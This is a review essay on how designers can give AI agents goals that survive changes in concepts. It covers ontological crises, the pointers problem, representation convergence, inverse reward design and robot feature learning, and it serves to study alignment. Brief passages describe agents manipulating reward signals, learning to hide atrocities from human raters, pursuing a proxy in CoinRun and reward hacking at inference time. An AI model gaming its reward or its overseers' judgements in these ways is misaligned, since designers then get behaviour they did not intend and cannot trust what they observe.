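In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) considers an agent that replaces the concepts its designer used to define its goal. An ontology here is the agent's model of what exists and how those things behave. In the paper's example, an agent that knows classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designer defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to quantum physics, where atoms aren't clearly defined objects, and it can no longer tell from its goal which states are good.

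The designer could instead define the goal in terms of the agent's observations, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about what happens in the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for what happens, and the agent may try to manipulate the signal.

He proposes translating the goal from the old model to the new one. Both models have a finite number of hidden states. For each action *x*, a table *T*ˣ gives the chance of moving from any state to any other, and a table *A* gives the chance of each observation in each state. He looks for a map *φ* that assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states. The new state's utility, meaning how good it is for the agent's goal, is the average utility of the old states, weighted by these probabilities.

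A second map, *φ*⁻¹, goes from old states to new ones. If 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one, good maps should make these approximately true:

*φ*⁻¹ *T*₀ˣ *φ* ≈ *T*₁ˣ and *A*₀ *φ* ≈ *A*₁

Under the first condition, the agent can translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, translate the result back, and get roughly what the new model predicts directly. Under the second, both models predict the same observations. Matching conditions apply in the other direction. A search program adjusts the two maps to make the total mismatch as small as possible. (The printed formula also multiplies *A*₀*φ* by *φ*⁻¹, which looks like a slip, because tables of those sizes can't be multiplied.)

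De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the best map from ten runs of the search and the utilities that map gives for de Blanc's goal and for another goal, standing in the third of the four old cells.

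| New cell | Matching old cell | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The translation gives the sensible answer for de Blanc's goal, but it may not for the other goal. In the old corridor, the third cell from the left was also the second from the right, so the designer had no reason to say which she meant. The map sends the agent to new cell 4, the second from the right. If she wanted it three cells from the left-hand door, it will stop in the wrong place, much as the rat that chose levers by side pressed the wrong one once the lamps moved.

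De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it would take too long to compute for large models. It also assumes that the agent has the same sensors and actions under both models. The method matches states by what they predict, so it can't distinguish hidden states that predict the same things. Suppose a friend is either happy or only pretending, and the agent would observe the same things in both cases, whatever it did. Maps that swapped these two states would score equally well, even if the designer cared only about whether the friend was happy.

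### Wanting things that nobody observes

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth points out that people mostly care about latent variables, which are things they infer rather than observe. For example, someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living a happy life, and never find out whether they are.

Wentworth models a person as choosing actions to maximise 𝔼[*u*(*X*)], where *X* stands for the variables in that person's model of the world and *u* measures how good each combination of them is. The person can only act on an estimate of *u*, but wants *u* itself to be high. An AI system that learns from the person's judgements may optimise the estimate instead. In his example, someone ranks possible worlds using pictures the system shows them. One world contains a genocide in a remote country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as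 highly as a peaceful one. If a few other worlds rank low because their pictures include news reports of mass graves, the system may learn that the person wants genocides kept out of the news.

If the system describes its possible actions and asks a person to rank them, the person may not be able to foresee the consequences or may lack the concepts to understand the actions. Someone living before modern science, for example, would lack the concepts to understand genetic engineering. Observing people's choices isn't enough either, because those choices don't reveal how much people value the happiness of others they can't affect.

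The pointers problem is to find out which things in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" should mean. Sometimes a variable corresponds to nothing. For example, a person may want ghosts to be happy, but ghosts probably don't exist. An AI system that adopts the person's model may then predict the world badly, while one that uses a better model may have no variable for what the person wants.

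This is harder than de Blanc's case, where the agent has access to both models, because here one of the models is in a person's head. Wentworth considered the pointers problem the main conceptual barrier to making AI systems do what people want. That may be too strong, since an agent can share a concept with its designers and still not pursue it. In CoinRun, the designers could point to the coin on the screen, but the agent ran past it because training had made it pursue something else.

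Wentworth thinks some concepts will carry over. Trees, for example, form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and you can learn something about other trees by examining one. He expects even an alien with a very different model of the world could recognise the pattern, because it helps with prediction.

### Do different learners arrive at the same concepts?

*Natural Latents* (2025) shows when a concept in one model is guaranteed to have a translation in another. Suppose two cards always match in colour, but their numbers are drawn independently. You can learn the shared colour from either card, and once you know it, seeing one card doesn't help you predict anything more about the other. Colour is then a natural latent, so it is guaranteed to translate. The exact condition is strict. If the numbers also tend to be similar without being equal, colour no longer accounts for everything the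 cards have in common, and no exact natural latent exists. The paper notes that the interesting cases in practice are usually approximate, and that sometimes even an approximate natural latent doesn't exist.

Whether real learners converge is an empirical question, and most of the recent debate is about the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, neural networks' internal representations grow more alike as the networks become more capable, even if one network learned from images and another from text.

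Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, question how researchers measured this. They used 1,024 images with matching texts and compared 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. A local measure takes each item, lists the ten others that each model represents as most similar to it, and counts how many appear on both lists. Unrelated models would share about 1% of these neighbours (10 out of 1,023). Global measures compare the whole pattern of similarities across all items. They can come out high by chance when a model uses many numbers to represent each item and the researchers test few items. Researchers also usually report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other, which gives 100 chances of a lucky match for two 10-layer models and 2,500 for two 50-layer models.

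To correct for luck, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs, so that texts no longer belonged to their images, and calculated the score again many times. They took a threshold *τ* that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and computed

calibrated score = (score − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*), or 0 if the score is below *τ*

The correction lowers a raw score of 0.5 to 0.17 if *τ* is 0.4, but only to 0.49 if *τ* is 0.02. It reduced the correlation between CKA, a common global measure, and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The local measure's correlation stayed near 0.85. The models' representations increasingly matched in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours are.

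Later papers disagree about how to interpret this. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the global trend can vanish because of how Gröger and colleagues calibrated the best match over layers, so global convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but concedes that there is no consensus on what the models are converging to.

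The most direct evidence against a shared model of reality comes from *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. Untrained models were more alike (CKA score 0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so much of the similarity seems to come from the models' shared design. The models converged mostly in how they process their input, and they converged most on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. But these figures come from a global measure, so they aren't evidence against the finding about neighbours. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more general doubt that some of the measured agreement may reflect spurious correlations that different models pick up.

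All of this compares models with other models, but a designer needs to know how an agent's concepts compare with her own. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) comes closer by examining whether the factors that are supposed to make models converge, such as size and training, also make them more similar to human brain activity. Even if a designer and an agent largely agreed on which things are most alike, the agent could still misunderstand an instruction. A designer and a robot may both regard a bread knife as the nearest thing to a carving knife, yet disagree about how close a letter opener is. If she tells the robot to keep knives away from children, they may disagree about whether that includes the letter opener.

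### Treating the written reward as evidence

If the designer can't count on shared concepts, the agent can at least avoid taking her instructions too literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) suggests that an agent should treat the reward it receives as evidence about what the designer wants. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly while preferring dirt paths to grass. She never thinks about lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it. When the robot later finds lava on the shortest route, it takes the reward literally and drives into the lava.

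The method assumes that Alice chose her reward because it led to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. Let *w* be a candidate for what she truly wants, written as a weight for each feature, such as each type of ground. Let *φ̃* be how much of each feature the robot meets in the training environment when it follows her written reward. The robot then calculates

*P*(*w* | written reward) ∝ *P*(*w*) × exp(*β* *w*·*φ̃*) / *Z*(*w*)

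*P*(*w*) is the probability the robot gave *w* beforehand, and *β* is how good the robot assumes Alice is at writing rewards. *Z*(*w*) is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written, so that a candidate isn't favoured just because it makes every behaviour look good.

For example, suppose that in training the robot can reach the target over 6 squares of dirt or 4 squares of grass. Alice writes a reward of −1 for each dirt square and −2 for each grass square, so the robot takes the dirt route. Suppose also that half the rewards she might have written lead to each route, and let *β* be 1. If her true reward for grass is −2 per square, the dirt route is worth −6 and the grass route −8, and the chance that she writes a reward leading to the dirt route is *e*⁻⁶ / (*e*⁻⁶ + *e*⁻⁸) = 88%. If her true reward for grass is −1 per square, the grass route is worth −4, and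 the chance falls to 12%. The reward she wrote is therefore good evidence that she dislikes grass.

It leaves the robot's uncertainty about lava unchanged. Neither route contains lava, so the chance is the same whether her penalty for it is 0 or 100 per square.

The robot still has to plan with this uncertainty. Suppose it can take a shortcut over 2 squares of lava or a route over 6 squares of dirt, which is worth −6. If the plausible rewards for lava are −10, 0 and +10 per square, with an average of 0, a robot that plans by averages takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot judge each route by its worst plausible reward. The shortcut is then worth −20, so the robot takes the dirt route.

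Their simulated robots avoided lava far more often this way than robots that took the reward literally. In another test, two sensors classified every type of ground the same way during training, but one misclassified lava as the target and the other misclassified it as grass. The robot couldn't tell which sensor Alice's reward relied on, so it went to a target that both sensors classified correctly.

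The assumption about shared concepts matters in a harder version, where no feature stands for lava. The robot receives only 50 numbers for each square, and lava produces different numbers from dirt, grass or the target. When Alice's reward was a formula applied directly to these numbers, the robot still mostly avoided lava. It did worse when her reward relied on a program that first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. Such a program has to label lava as one of the three, and sometimes labels it as the target. Labeling lava as something familiar removes much of the information that would have made the robot cautious.

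According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the method takes as known the written reward, the other rewards the designer could have written, and how the agent would behave under each. It also needs the right features, and the agent must be able to build the true reward from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot that records ground types only as amounts of red, green and blue. No simple weighting of the three colours is likely to match what Alice wants, so the inference would go wrong however carefully the robot carried it out.

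Caution also has a drawback, because a robot that expects the worst from anything new will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore expect that the agent will have to ask the designer questions. Varied training environments would reduce the number of surprises, but only for novelties that a person or program includes in them.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) applies a related idea, hedging against an imperfect reward, to language-model systems that produce several answers and use the reward to pick one. The harder the system selects for that reward, the more likely it is to choose an answer that exploits a flaw in it, so the paper's HedgeTune algorithm calibrates how hard the system selects. HedgeTune doesn't infer what the designer meant, so it doesn't test the inference at the centre of inverse reward design.

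### Working out what someone has noticed

A designer can also demonstrate what she wants, but an observer may mistake a gap in her knowledge for a preference, as with the commuter who wrongly believed the short road was closed. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) try to prevent this kind of mistake in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a person plans with the true rules of the environment. From the person's path *ζ*, Rane and colleagues infer the reward *R* together with the construal *T̃*, the simplified rules that the person plans with:

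*P*(*R*, *T̃* | *ζ*) ∝ *P*(*ζ* | *R*, *T̃*) × *P*(*R*, *T̃*)

They tested this in mazes with a pink goal, a yellow goal and three-by-three blocks of blue squares. Some blocks have lighter blue notches that a person can walk through, but the other squares are impassable. Some simulated people knew about the notches, and others treated every block as solid. Each simulated person walked through three mazes.

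A person who prefers pink but doesn't know about the notches can still reach pink in one maze. In the other two, pink is accessible only through a notch, so they settle for yellow. The table gives a simplified calculation of how likely each type of person is to choose pink once and then yellow twice, assuming that someone who believes both goals are accessible picks their favourite 90% of the time.

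| What the person wants and knows | Chance of pink, yellow, yellow |
|---|---|
| Wants pink, knows about notches | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Wants yellow, knows about notches | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Wants pink, doesn't know | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Wants yellow, doesn't know | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

An observer who assumes everyone knows about the notches considers only the top two rows, and is 90% sure the person wants yellow. An observer who starts by treating all four types as equally likely is 83% sure the person wants pink. Rane and colleagues' two models differed in the same way. The model that ignored construals gave a confident but wrong answer, and the joint model gave the right one. When the person knew about the notches, both models did about equally well.

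An assistant that mistakenly thinks Alice prefers a fast-food place will keep taking her there. If it realises that she would rather go to the bakery but thinks the way is locked, it can show her the unlocked building. The pointers problem is easy to solve here because the bakery exists in both her model and the assistant's.

The paper also gives a theoretical limit on how much an observer can lose by ignoring construals:

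performance gap ≤ *γ* × *R*max / (1 − *γ*)² × largest difference between the true and construed rules

*R*max is the largest reward in absolute value and *γ* is the discount factor. The last term measures how much the two sets of rules differ in their predictions for a single move, and it reaches its maximum of 2 when a person mistakes an open notch for a wall. If *γ* is 0.9 and *R*max is 1, the limit is 0.9 / 0.01 × 2 = 180. But total discounted rewards can then only lie between −10 and 10, so no gap can exceed 20 anyway, and the formula adds no information about the notches. The mazes are better evidence that ignoring construals does harm.

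Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked whether each walker realised they could pass through the notches, and which goal the walker preferred. In the revealing case, 70% correctly answered pink, compared with 98 or 99% who answered correctly in the other three. People's average answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint model's and at 0.76 with those of the model that ignored construals, but each correlation is based on only four points.

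The paper presents this as evidence that people reason about one another's concepts. However, the experiment's instructions told participants that walkers might not be paying attention to the notches, and that a goal could then seem inaccessible to those walkers. The experiment therefore shows that most people can take this possibility into account once told about it, but not that they would have thought of it themselves.

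Rane and colleagues also gave the joint model the two possible construals, but they acknowledge that real situations have countless features that a person might notice or miss. Like inverse rational control, the method fails if the person's construal isn't among those given to the observer.

### Teaching a robot what matters to a person

Andreea Bobu and her colleagues propose that a robot learn which features of a situation people care about before, or separately from, learning what they want. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) argue that methods for learning from people usually assume the robot already represents what matters to them. When a person corrects a robot that is carrying coffee, the correction reflects features the person cares about, perhaps the mug's distance from a laptop, but the robot interprets it using its own features. If it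 has no feature for that distance, it will attribute the correction to something else.

They measure how well a robot's representation matches a person's in this way:

alignment = −(smallest error in recovering the person's features from the robot's) − *λ* × (number of features the robot has)

The error is the sum, over many situations, of the squared differences between the person's features and the robot's estimates of them. The robot can estimate each one only as a weighted sum of its own features, with fixed weights. The penalty *λ* discourages irrelevant features. Suppose a person cares about the distance to the laptop and the tilt of the mug. A robot that represents only tilt has few features but can't recover the distance. A robot that stores the coordinates of every object has enough information, but distance isn't a weighted sum of coordinates, so it still has a high error, and its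 extra features increase the penalty. A robot with just the two features the person uses has no error and a small penalty.

Nobody can observe a person's features directly, so the robot has to ask about them or infer them. After reviewing more than 100 papers, Bobu and colleagues conclude that better alignment always requires more human effort. People can give more demonstrations, build the features by hand, or design good practice tasks that the robot can learn the features from.

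Earlier methods of this kind had people help construct features one at a time, or learned features from judgements of similarity. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) points out that these methods relied on a hand-made list of features or on simple inputs such as positions. Its method learns what matters in camera images from people's preferences between behaviours, a setting that *What Matters to You?* (2023) had also studied.

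The most recent test, in *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025, from Bobu's group), uses language models to save some of the effort. A robot arm delivered a mug near a table, a laptop and a person. The robot's state was a list of 19 numbers for positions and rotations. If a demonstrator moved the mug along a curved path, they might have wanted to keep it away from the laptop, keep it close to the person, or simply preferred curved paths.

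The researchers gave GPT-4o the person's instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop", and asked which of the 19 numbers were relevant to it. During training, they randomly changed the irrelevant numbers and penalised any resulting change in the robot's learned reward. In effect, the robot learns from the instruction which situations to treat as the same. For the rat in the box with the lamps, an instruction to follow the red lamp would make side irrelevant.

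The method matched or beat an earlier one that simply fed the instruction into the reward model, and on average it needed 4.7 times fewer demonstrations to reach comparable performance. It also worked despite some of the language model's mistakes. Deleting the numbers judged irrelevant worked well when the list of relevant ones was perfect, but poorly with GPT-4o's list, because the robot couldn't use relevant numbers that GPT-4o had left out. With a penalty instead, the robot could still learn from those numbers if the demonstrations gave enough evidence that they mattered.

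People's instructions are often incomplete, so the researchers also tested commands like "Stay away". They had GPT-5 compare the demonstration with the shortest path and work out what the person wanted the robot to avoid. Its suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. Of the numbers marked relevant, 53% really were relevant with the ambiguous commands, 71% with the clarified ones, and 79% when the command was clear to begin with. However, the researchers trained the robot using the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, which a robot in someone's home couldn't identify.

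The method also worked on a real robot arm, using 1,200 demonstrations that two experts gave by guiding the arm by hand. When the robot chose a path using its learned reward, the path's true reward fell short of the best available path's by 44.8% less than with the earlier method, or 59.4% less with a perfect list of relevant numbers. But the experts demonstrated preferences the researchers had assigned, all of them combinations of five features such as distance from the table, so the experiment doesn't test whether the robot could learn what an ordinary user cares about.

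The method assumes that the language model interprets the instruction as the person means it, and that the robot's 19 numbers capture everything the person cares about. If the person wants the robot to slow down when the mug is full, no selection of those numbers will help, because none of them measures how full the mug is. Somebody would have to notice the missing feature and teach it to the robot, which takes the kind of effort the language model was meant to save.
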